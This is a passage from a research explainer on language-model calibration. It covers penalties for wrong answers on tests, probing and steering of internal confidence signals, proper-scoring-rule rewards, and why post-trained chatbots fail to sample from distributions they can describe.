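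If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − k(1 − p). "I don't know" scores zero.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
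| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty for a wrong answer must be t / (1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. Some school exams have used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which another language model grades replies on a scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a decent reply that contains falsehoods. They propose that the instructions of existing tests state the confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for wrong answers. Experimenters could then check whether a model answers fewer questions, and gets a larger share of them right, as the threshold rises. This would test the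 model's calibration without requiring it to state a probability.

The argument about test scores assumes that developers train or select models to do well on these tests. That seems likely, since developers compete on the results. Training can also directly create the incentive to guess, if the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

Biased reward models explain inflated percentages better than right-or-wrong grading does. Such grading ignores the stated confidence, so a model could guess, add "I'm about 30% sure" and lose no points. It makes guessing a better strategy than answering "I don't know", but it doesn't reward writing 95% instead of 30%.

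### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. They put the same answer either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message, and then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. On MMLU they did this for all four options of every question, so the model would not have chosen most of the answers attributed to it.

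Confidence was higher when the answer seemed to be the model's own:

| How the model gave its confidence | Rise in confidence, six open models | Rise in ECE, six open models | Rise in confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 15.8 points | 0.098 | 7.6 points |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 | 11.2 points |
| Phrase | 26.8 points | 0.261 | 22.2 points |

A model's confidence in the four options of a question should add up to 100%, since only one is right. The total averaged between 135% and 243% when the options came from the user, depending on the method, and between 198% and 315% when they came from the assistant. The models were therefore overconfident in both cases, but more so about the assistant's answers.

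Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. The researchers suggest that a model treats an answer as likely to be right because it seems to have produced that answer itself.

This inference would be reasonable in ordinary use. The post-trained models got about 73% of the MMLU questions right, so an answer that a model chose is much more likely to be correct than an option picked at random. The experiment gave the models misleading evidence by putting options they had not chosen in the assistant's message, and part of the rise in confidence may be a sensible response to that evidence.

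Misleading evidence can't explain the whole effect, because it also appeared on questions without listed options. On grade-school mathematics and an open-ended version of MMLU, average confidence was 7.5 to 19.6 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's message, and calibration was worse. One prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and this difference in wording may have contributed to the result.

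The result suggests an easy remedy. After a model answers, a user can paste the answer into a new message as if someone else had written it and ask how likely it is to be correct. According to the paper, this often brings the calibration of post-trained models close to that of base models. However, post-training can't be assumed to cause the whole effect, because the researchers did not run this comparison on base models, which have no assistant role.

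### When post-training improves calibration

Post-training doesn't always harm calibration, although GPT-4's charts show that it can. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared LLaVA and Qwen-VL models, which answer questions about images, before and after fine-tuning and found that calibration improved on more of the datasets than it worsened on. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are another example, since they come from the same base model but R1's confidence tracked difficulty far better.

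Post-training can also remove errors that a model learned from people. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* states that the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, but the RLHF version was much better. OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained questions from the test, so some of the improvement could come from memorisation. If the improvement is genuine, the same process that made GPT-4's letter probabilities less reliable also made it less likely to repeat popular myths.

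How post-training changes a model's confidence depends on what the training rewards. Leng and colleagues corrected their reward model by training it further on replies with random confidence scores. It then scored good replies higher when their confidence was high and bad replies higher when their confidence was low. On grade-school mathematics, a version of Llama 3 trained with this reward model had an ECE 6.44 points lower and accuracy 2.73 points higher than one trained with the ordinary reward model.

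They also tried a method that leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the stated confidence from a reply, obtains a score r for the rest, and compares this with a running average m of recent scores. If s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

For a reply that scores one point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. For a reply one point below average, the signs reverse. This adjustment also improved calibration, but it is linear in the stated confidence, so the reward is always highest at 100% for a reply above average and at 0% for one below.

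A proper scoring rule avoids this problem. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from the reward for correctness:

c − (s − c)²

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (s − p)² = p² − (s − p)²

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of exactly p, which gives an expected reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) uses a reward of this kind.

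Both parts of the reward are necessary. If training rewarded only correctness, the stated confidence would not affect the reward. If it rewarded only a small squared error, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0%.

A logarithmic score is also proper, but adding it to the reward for correctness can make an obviously wrong answer score higher than one that might be right. An answer with an even chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would have an expected reward of 0.5 − ln 2, or about −0.19. An obviously wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would have a reward of zero.

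All these rewards require a way to judge whether the answer is right. A computer can check answers in mathematics and much of programming, and an answer key is enough for trivia. For medical advice or a summary of a disputed subject, developers have to rely on human raters or reward models, and a bias against hedging can then affect the training again.

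## What a model knows about its own uncertainty and what it reports

A chatbot that writes "95%" after a wrong answer may still contain information that the answer is doubtful. To say that the model "knows" this can mean at least three things, in rising order of strength:

1. The signal is readable: someone who examines the model's internal activity can tell its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance.
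2. The signal is in use: it affects what the model does, such as whether it answers or declines.
3. The signal is reportable: the model can state it in words or numbers that match how often it is right.

A model's internal activity can contain a good deal of information about its errors that its stated confidence does not. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) had Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answer 1,000 trivia questions and state its confidence. It got 57.2% right but stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time. Given a right answer and a wrong answer picked at random, its stated confidence favoured the right one 55.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On the same test, a measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens scored 70.1%, and a statistical reading of its internal activity scored 80.5%.

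### Probes and steering

For every token it reads or writes, each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called activations. A linear probe turns such a list into one score by a weighted sum:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are activations. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the score predicts something they already know, such as whether the model's answer was right, and then test the probe on new questions.

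A successful probe shows only that the signal can be read from the model's activations. Researchers train the probe on answers already marked right or wrong, so it may find a pattern that the model never uses. Suppose a model gets most questions about footballers right and most questions about medieval bishops wrong. Its activations will differ between the two subjects because it has to write about them. A probe could predict the model's errors from the subject alone, even if nothing in the model represented the chance of an error.

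Steering tests whether a signal is in use. Researchers add a fixed list of numbers v to the activations while the model runs:

new activations = old activations + α × v

Researchers often compute a steering vector v by subtracting the model's average activations when it states low confidence from its average activations when it states high confidence. They then multiply v by a number α, which sets the strength, and add the result to the model's activations. If the model's confidence rises when α is positive and falls when α is negative, activity along v influences the output.

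Probing and steering can give different results. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, applied both to Gemma 3 27B, a larger relative of Cacioli's model. At some tokens, probes could read both the correctness of the answer and the confidence the model would state, yet steering there had no effect.

### How a model arrives at a stated confidence

Kumaran and colleagues studied when a model computes its confidence in an answer. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break, instructions to rate the answer, and a colon, after which the model wrote its rating. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the instructions that follow. If steering those activations changes the rating, the model has begun to evaluate its answer before processing the instructions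 to rate it.

Steering at the line break changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the colon, it worked best later, in layers 30 to 35. Copying the activations at the line break from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating lowered the second question's rating, although that question and its answer stayed the same.

In another test, Kumaran and colleagues stopped the colon from drawing on the line break. The first token of the rating changed in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% in a control. Stopping the colon from drawing on the question and answer had no more effect than the control. They conclude that the model evaluates its answer automatically, stores the result just after the answer and retrieves it later. They think stated confidence comes mainly from this process, though probably not only from it. Tests on Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model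 Magistral Small 24B gave broadly similar results.

The model therefore uses the stored signal, at least to produce its rating. The signal also carries information beyond the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. However, the model's rating was slightly worse than the average token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. It ranked a right answer above a wrong one 71% of the time, compared with about 75% for the average token probability.

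Other parts of a model may raise its confidence for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for these parts in the post-trained 3B versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. They took questions that the model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer in the prompt with the correct one, and asked for its confidence again. They selected the cases where this sharply lowered the model's confidence and traced which components accounted for the drop. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers. Removing less than 0.6% of the connections between components eliminated 74–79% of the model's preference for high confidence ratings over low ones.

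A control experiment on the Qwen model tested whether these components respond to the truth. When asked for the occupation of a man named Henry Feilden, for instance, the model had said "architect", and the researchers tried four replacements. The figures below are averages over many such questions. They give the change in the gap between the model's raw scores for high and low confidence numbers:

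| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount whatever replaced the original answer. The components seem to raise confidence in the answer the model would give, whether or not it is right. However, Zhao and colleagues had left out the cases in which the correct answer raised the model's confidence. When they analysed those separately, they found a different set of components, and the two top tens did not overlap. The Qwen model therefore has a mechanism that raises confidence largely regardless of correctness, though its confidence sometimes does depend on whether the answer is correct.

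Steering these components away from high confidence improved calibration. On one set of trivia questions, Llama's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.063 at one steering strength and to 0.020 at a slightly higher one. But its Brier score rose from 0.146 to 0.161 between those two strengths, so its resolution must have worsened. A standard statistical correction of the stated numbers, fitted on half the questions, reached an ECE of 0.008 without changing the model. The steering result is therefore more useful as evidence about what causes miscalibration than as a way to fix it.

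### Accuracy and confidence as separate directions

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models represent their accuracy and their stated confidence separately. They studied base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and measured accuracy by having a model answer each question 50 times. They fitted an accuracy probe to activations from a prompt that asked only for an answer, and a confidence probe to activations from one that asked only for a rating. On new questions in Qwen2.5 7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

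The weights of the two probes were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The two quantities can still be related. For example, if the accuracy probe uses only the activation h₁ and the confidence probe uses only h₂, their weights are perpendicular. But if h₁ and h₂ have a correlation of 0.8 across questions, the outputs of the two probes do too.

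Miao and Ungar also compared directions by subtracting average activations, as in steering. The cosine reached +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, and −0.63 when it was also instructed to solve the problem. They conclude that reasoning interferes with the model's assessment of itself. But the model was supposed to give its rating before its solution, and they describe taking the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem may alone have caused the reversal.

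Their steering experiments are stronger evidence that the confidence direction affects stated confidence. On mathematics problems, steering moved the average stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. A direction taken from the base model also worked in the post-trained version, where steering with it lowered average stated confidence from 88% to 11%. Post-training had greatly raised the model's stated confidence without removing the direction that controls it.

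Miao and Ungar then combined the two signals. For each mathematics problem, the probe estimated the model's accuracy, and a program chose the value of α that would make the stated confidence match the estimate. Mistral's ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.033 and Qwen's from 0.360 to 0.107. Miao and Ungar describe the original miscalibration as "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

The experiment supports only part of that description, because the researchers themselves built the link between the probe's estimate and the model's stated confidence. They trained the probe on an answer key, used more labelled questions to turn its scores into probabilities, and used an outside program to steer the stated confidence. Printing the probe's estimate next to the answer would have given the user much the same information. The experiment shows that a probe can read the model's accuracy and that its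 stated confidence can be adjusted, but not that the model could report its accuracy unaided.

### Hedges, abstentions and numbers

A model can express doubt without giving a number, and in at least one model the form greatly affected how often it wrongly expressed certainty. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, August 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 450 short stories. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil must be in the blue box. If it rules out only white, the pencil might be in the blue box or the red one. The model had to complete a sentence about the pencil, answer a question with "I don't know" as an option, or rate its certainty from 1 to 5. When the story left the answer uncertain, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the sentences, 27% of the answers and 80% of the ratings.

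The researchers used a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of features, each active in particular contexts. They picked the 20 that did most to push the model towards words such as "might". Suppressing these features in stories where the model had hedged correctly reduced its correct responses from 99% to zero. Suppressing the 20 leading features for certainty had no effect on the certain stories. Mazzaccara and colleagues infer that certainty is this model's default and that a small group of features has to override it. They then tripled the activity of the uncertainty features in cases where the model had been wrongly certain:

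| Form of expression | Errors | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

The same signal can therefore control hedging and partly control abstention, but have almost no effect on the model's numerical rating. Before the change, the model already gave the rating "5" an average probability of 95% in the cases it got wrong, so the features could do little to alter its choice. This is consistent with the earlier comparison of 80 models, in which confidence expressed in words was better calibrated than confidence stated as a number.

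The 80% figure may overstate the model's overconfidence, though. The prompt asked how confident the model was about the answer to a yes/no question. If the right answer is that nobody can tell, a rating of 5 could mean the model is certain of that. The study also covers only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

### Do decisions follow stated confidence?

A model that reports doubt may still act as if it had none. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) tested this by letting models choose between answering and abstaining. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points and abstaining scored zero. The prompt stated the penalty, which ranged from 0.1 to 100. As with the exam penalties in the previous section, answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds λ / (1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of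 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. At a penalty of 10, answering with 67% confidence has an expected loss of 2.6 points.

The ten models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties, and their stated confidence hardly changed either. These are the results for four of them on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The researchers divided the scores by 1 + λ to make different penalties comparable:

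| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with it | Score with own decisions | Score if an outside rule applied the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |

Wang and colleagues take the better scores in the last column as evidence that the stated confidence contained useful information that the models failed to use, but that conclusion is doubtful on this test. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, and all ten models scored below zero even with the outside rule. Their stated confidence was badly calibrated, with ECEs of 0.47 to 0.85, and the rule raised their scores mainly by making them answer fewer questions.

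The evidence is better on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Averaged over all penalties, GPT-5-mini scored 0.25 with its own decisions, which were usually to answer, and 0.32 with the rule. Always abstaining would have scored zero, so the rule did better than both alternatives. On these questions, the model could have made better decisions by using its stated confidence.

The researchers first told the models to provide their "best answer", which may have encouraged them to answer rather than abstain. In a second version, the researchers told them to use their confidence to decide and to abstain if it was too low. This had almost no effect, so an unclear instruction is an unlikely explanation. The models may also have acted on an internal estimate that differed from the number they wrote. If so, that estimate also led to poor decisions, since answering lost them so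 many points.

Some signals do influence behaviour. Mazzaccara and colleagues made Qwen3-4B abstain more by strengthening a few features, and in the programming experiments by Barkan and colleagues, some models turned down more jobs after seeing their own failures. But the ten models lacked a threshold for answering that rose with the penalty for wrong answers. This may be because developers mostly trained and compared them on tests without such a penalty.

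### Training a model to report the signal

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state a probability p after its answer. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. This is the squared-error reward from the previous section, which is highest on average when the model states its true chance of being right.

Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that wrote "36%" after every answer would also have had a very small ECE, but its Brier score would have been about 0.23. The trained model's lower Brier score shows that its stated confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

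Guo and colleagues believe that the training sharpened a signal the model already had. They compared the model's activations before and after training, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when the overall structure is the same. At the token where the model states its confidence, the measure stayed close to 1 in every layer. The model's next-token probabilities also changed mainly at that token, and hardly at all during the reasoning. This suggests that the training did not have to build a new representation. It doesn't show that the original model contained a ready-made probability, because the rewards gave it information thousands of times about which of its answers were right, and it could have learned from this what a given internal state implies about accuracy.

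In a second experiment, they trained the model to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning. The rewards were:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If the model has a chance q of being right, writing the marker is worthwhile when 3.5q > 5q − 2(1 − q), or when q is below about 57%. The share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59% across six sets of questions. This time the activations changed considerably in the late layers, so the researchers think the model had to develop a new internal state for this kind of report.

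Training by reward can fail if a model nearly always states the same confidence. The model learns from the rewards for the replies it produces, so if it never writes "30%", training can't reinforce that answer even when it would have scored better. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this problem and proposes first training the model on examples with more varied confidence.

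Lack of variety also explains why Cacioli's first attempt to improve Gemma 3 4B failed. Cacioli had preregistered the attempt, publishing the plan and the criteria for success in advance. Gemma answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and was to be trained to state a confidence based on how many answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid teaching it wrong answers, the plan used only questions where its most common answer was correct. This left 1,107 examples, nearly all with a target close to 95%. After training, stated confidence favoured a right answer over a wrong one only 50.9% of the time, down from 55.4%, and accuracy had fallen by 7.6 points.

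Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan. The figure rose to 77.4%. A control model that learned the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 50.1%, so the improvement depended on the targets. But the main model's stated confidence was now almost always 5% or 95%. The model was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated 5% and 77.1% of those it rated 95%, for an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy on the trivia questions was again more than seven points lower than before training.

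Cacioli describes the method as compressing the consistency of ten replies into a single statement, but the method counts correct replies, which requires an answer key. Consistency measures only how often the replies agree, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent. Gemma got all ten replies wrong on 729 of the questions, and the training taught it to state low confidence on those. On MMLU, which was not used in the training, the model's confidence favoured the right answer only 61.6% of the time. This is an exploratory result from one small model and one training run, and Cacioli says it needs replication.

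### Do models secretly hold calibrated probabilities?

These experiments support the claim that some models contain more information about their errors than their stated confidence reflects. They do not show that these models contain accurate probabilities and merely fail to report them.

A signal can rank answers well without giving a probability for any of them. Miao and Ungar needed labelled questions to convert their probe's scores into percentages, and such a conversion may not hold for other kinds of question. A score that corresponds to 80% accuracy on easy trivia might correspond to 40% on an expert exam. The models that Kadavath and colleagues trained to predict their own success were similarly miscalibrated on new kinds of task.

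The signal may also reflect the difficulty of the question more than anything specific to the model. Miao and Ungar's probe made its estimates before the model began to answer. A mathematics teacher who read the same problems could probably predict many of the model's failures too, by recognising which problems are hard. Researchers could look for knowledge specific to the model by checking whether its activations predict its own errors better than another model's activations do.

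Researchers need access to a model's activations for this kind of work, so most of the evidence comes from open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The largest model in these interpretability studies had 27 billion. Wang and colleagues tested commercial models, but without access to their activations. The gap between what a model knows about its uncertainty and what it reports may be smaller in larger models, at least on familiar questions. In tests by Tian and colleagues, GPT-4's stated probabilities were well calibrated on trivia.

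Even a perfect estimate of whether one answer is right doesn't give the probabilities of the other possible answers. Suppose a model predicts that a loaded die will land on six and correctly gives this a 40% chance. Its confidence in six would be the same whether the other five faces had a 12% chance each or one of them had nearly all of the remaining 60%. Similarly, "the pencil might be in the blue box" is correct whether the chance is 50% or 5%. The probes, steering and training described here all dealt with a single rating or with the choice between certainty and doubt, and none of them tested whether a model holds accurate probabilities for every possible outcome.

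## Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model might state the right probability for every face of a loaded die and still answer "six" each time a user asks it to simulate a roll. In recent chatbots, the stated probabilities often differ widely from the frequencies in repeated simulations.

### What repeated sampling requires

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far a model's samples are from the distribution it should follow. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, and the model answers A on every call. Then

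TV = ½ × (|1.0 − 0.7| + |0.0 − 0.3|) = 0.30

If the target is 70% A and 30% B, a model that always answers A has a total variation distance (TV) of 0.30, because 30% of its answers would have to change from A to B. Always giving the same answer produces a higher TV when the target is more even. With five equally likely options, the TV is 0.80. Even a perfect sampler has a TV slightly above zero because of chance. With 200 draws, it averages about 0.03 for the 70/30 target and 0.06 for five equally likely options.

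*Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) separates the network, which computes the token probabilities, from the sampling function, which uses a random number between 0 and 1 to choose a token. The network therefore doesn't have to produce any randomness itself. For the 70/30 target, it only has to give A a probability of 0.7. The sampling function could then return A if the random number is below 0.7 and B otherwise. Separate calls contain no record of earlier answers, so the model can't make up for a run of As by answering B.

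Errors can come from the distribution or from the sampling. In one of Simmons's examples, a model gives heads a probability of 0.51 and tails 0.49. If the sampling function always takes the most probable token, the output is heads every time. With ordinary random sampling, few users would notice the bias.

### One answer on nearly every call

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o a target distribution and asked for one answer per call, 200 times for each target. They used ordinary random sampling, so the sampling function was not at fault:

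| Target | Most frequent answer | TV |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 30% | 100% of calls | 0.30 |
| 50%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 50% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 98% | 0.48 |
| 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Five options at 20% each | 94% | 0.74 |

The instructions did affect the model's answers. On the second target, it never chose any of the three options that the target gave a probability of zero. When the researchers reversed the 70/30 target so that B was more likely, it answered B on every call. It seems to have treated the target as a question about which option to choose.

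GPT-4o did no better when it was given no target distribution. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls, and when asked to simulate a coin flip, it answered heads 85% of the time.

Jang and colleagues repeated the tests on five other post-trained models. The last column is the average TV over five target distributions:

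| Model | Favourite number from 1 to 100 | Share of calls | Average TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 0.39 |

GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o. It gave 59 different numbers in 200 calls, while a fair draw would give about 87. The problem may be shrinking in some newer models, but GPT-5.4 still had a total variation distance of 0.30 on five equal options and 0.50 on one of the unequal targets.

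### Why a higher temperature is not enough

Users can make a model's output more varied by raising a setting called temperature. The network gives each token a raw score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities. If the scores of two options differ by g, the odds between them are

e^(g / T) to 1

For the 70/30 target, the gap between A and B in GPT-4o was more than 14 nats, the unit for differences on this scale. At the normal temperature of 1, a gap of 14 makes A about 1.2 million times as likely as B. The target needs odds of 7 to 3, so

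T = 14 / ln(7/3) = 14 / 0.847 ≈ 17

OpenAI allows a maximum temperature of 2, at which the odds are still about 1,100 to 1. A temperature of 17 would be useless even if OpenAI allowed it, because it would also make tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens likely. In the coin-flipping tests in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), Van Koevering and Kleinberg could no longer find a coin flip in replies above a temperature of 1.5 because the replies contained so much random text.

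No single temperature would suit every target either, and no finite temperature gives exactly even odds to two options with different scores. The request itself can also move the odds further from the target. Asking for A 70% of the time and B 30% widened the gap between them from 6.5 nats to 14.75, making B much less likely.

### Can the model describe what it fails to sample?

Jang and colleagues tried several ways to improve GPT-4o's sampling on a similar set of five targets: telling the model about its bias, showing it 20 examples in the right proportions and having it reason step by step. The average total variation distance (TV) stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. When the model instead wrote down the probability of each option and a computer drew 200 answers using those probabilities, the average TV was 0.03, about what random variation alone would produce.

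One failed attempt shows that the difficulty lies in generating a random number. The researchers told GPT-4o to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it to an answer, much as a sampling function does. For the 70/30 target, the numbers it wrote ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, all below 0.7, so the answer was always A.

Asking for a list of 20 answers in a single call also worked, again with an average TV of 0.03. But the answers came in nearly the same order in every list, so the model seems to have built one sequence with the right proportions rather than drawn 20 independent samples. When the researchers asked for a list of only one answer, the TV rose to between 0.30 and 0.60.

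These descriptions are weak evidence of knowledge, because the prompt contained the distribution. A model given "70% A and 30% B" can repeat those figures without understanding probability. The tests show that GPT-4o could process the request but failed to carry it out, which doesn't establish that it had a distribution of its own that it could not express.

In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had a computer draw 100 zeros and ones for each of 11 probabilities, then asked Llama 3.1 70B whether each set could have come from a given probability. The model was good at rejecting the wrong probabilities. It then drew its own samples for the same 11 probabilities. When given these samples in the same test, it often failed to match them to the probability it had been told to use. A model can't pass this test by copying, because recognising a distribution requires counting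 and comparison, so the result is better evidence that the model understood the distributions it failed to sample from.

The survey experiment by Jang and colleagues is a stronger test, because the prompt did not contain the correct percentages. They compared GPT-4o's answers with those of real respondents on 100 questions with five-point answer scales, taken from surveys by the American pollster Pew Research Center. In the sampling method, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. In the describing method, they asked GPT-4o in a single call for the percentage of the population that would choose each answer. The average TV was 0.46 for sampling and 0.22 for describing, in line with an earlier benchmark by Meister and colleagues.

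Sampling can go wrong even if the model has learned the right distribution. Suppose that 60% of every social group agree with a statement and 40% disagree. A model that gives each simulated person the most likely answer makes everyone agree, for a total variation distance (TV) of 0.40. GPT-4o behaved much like this. It answered 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each, and for 57 of them it gave the same answer every time.

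They also checked whether they had simulated the wrong people by matching the 100 descriptions to the people who had answered each question. This did not help, and the average TV was 0.48. Describing was better than sampling even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, where the average TV was 0.34 for describing and 0.49 for sampling, so its advantage was not limited to familiar topics.

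The survey result therefore answers the objection about copying from the prompt, but the good descriptions could have other explanations. Pew publishes its results, and GPT-4o may have memorised some of them. That would still be knowledge, but it would not mean that the model could predict how people would answer a new question. An average TV of 0.22 is also a large error, since it means that more than a fifth of the answers are in the wrong place. Judging how much the model knew would require comparing this figure with the error of a simple guess, such as 20% for every answer. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4o's simulated answers left out information it could otherwise give, but weaker evidence that it described public opinion accurately.

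### Base models sample better, but not well

Post-training seems to cause much of this problem. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions and found these average TVs:

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

They also tested OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from every stage of training. TV was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after training with rewards for answers that a program can check. More training does not by itself raise TV. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly without instructions, had a TV of 0.17.

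The base models saw three solved examples in the prompt and the post-trained models saw none, which weakens the comparison between them. To remove this difference, the researchers used the same prompt throughout and added different amounts of post-training's parameter change to the Qwen2.5 base model. The TV rose from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 125% of it.

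Preference training and rewards can push probability onto one answer, but the rise in OLMo-2 began earlier, during training on example answers. Mistral's developers also describe its post-training as using example answers and no human ratings. Example answers may have this effect because the data usually contain only one reply to each prompt, which could teach a model that every request has one proper answer.

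The base models were not good samplers either. Their average TV on these targets was 0.19 to 0.20, while a perfect sampler's would be about 0.04. All three had a TV of at least 0.30 on both targets with five unequal options. On the 70/30 target, the post-trained Llama did better than its base model, with a TV of 0.02 compared with 0.15.

A base model's calibration to its training text is no reason to expect it to sample perfectly. When a person writes "I picked a random number from 1 to 100", the number that follows is one they chose, and people don't choose randomly. Text in which someone states a 70/30 target and then makes one correct draw is presumably rare too. Next-token training therefore does little to teach a model to sample from a stated distribution.

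### Marbles and token probabilities

Repeated sampling gives only an estimate of a model's probabilities. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) read the probabilities directly in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*. In one example, a bag contains 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and somebody takes one without looking. Red should have a probability of just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

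The researchers had told the chat models to match their token probabilities to the numbers in the text, so this answer doesn't follow the instructions, though it might be defensible as a best guess because red is the likelier colour. They tested twelve chat models on thousands of such problems. GPT-4o's average error on the problems with colours, converted to TV, was about 0.28. Always choosing the more common colour would have given an error of about 0.33. Assigning that colour a probability of 70% every time would have reduced the error to about 0.11, which is lower than any model's.

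The colour names and their order also affected the results. With 51 purple marbles and 98 white ones, GPT-4o-mini gave purple a probability of 99.8%, when the correct figure was 34%. It tended to choose the first colour when "white" came second, and the more common colour when "white" came first. Llama 3.1 8B often favoured whichever colour came second.

Post-training had mixed effects in these tests. It made the models much more likely to name one of the colours in the text. The base models gave those colours only 30–54% of their total probability, so their calibration is hard to judge. But in a separate task, where models had to pick a number from a short range, post-training raised the average probability of the most likely number from 28% to 66%, when it should have been 23%.

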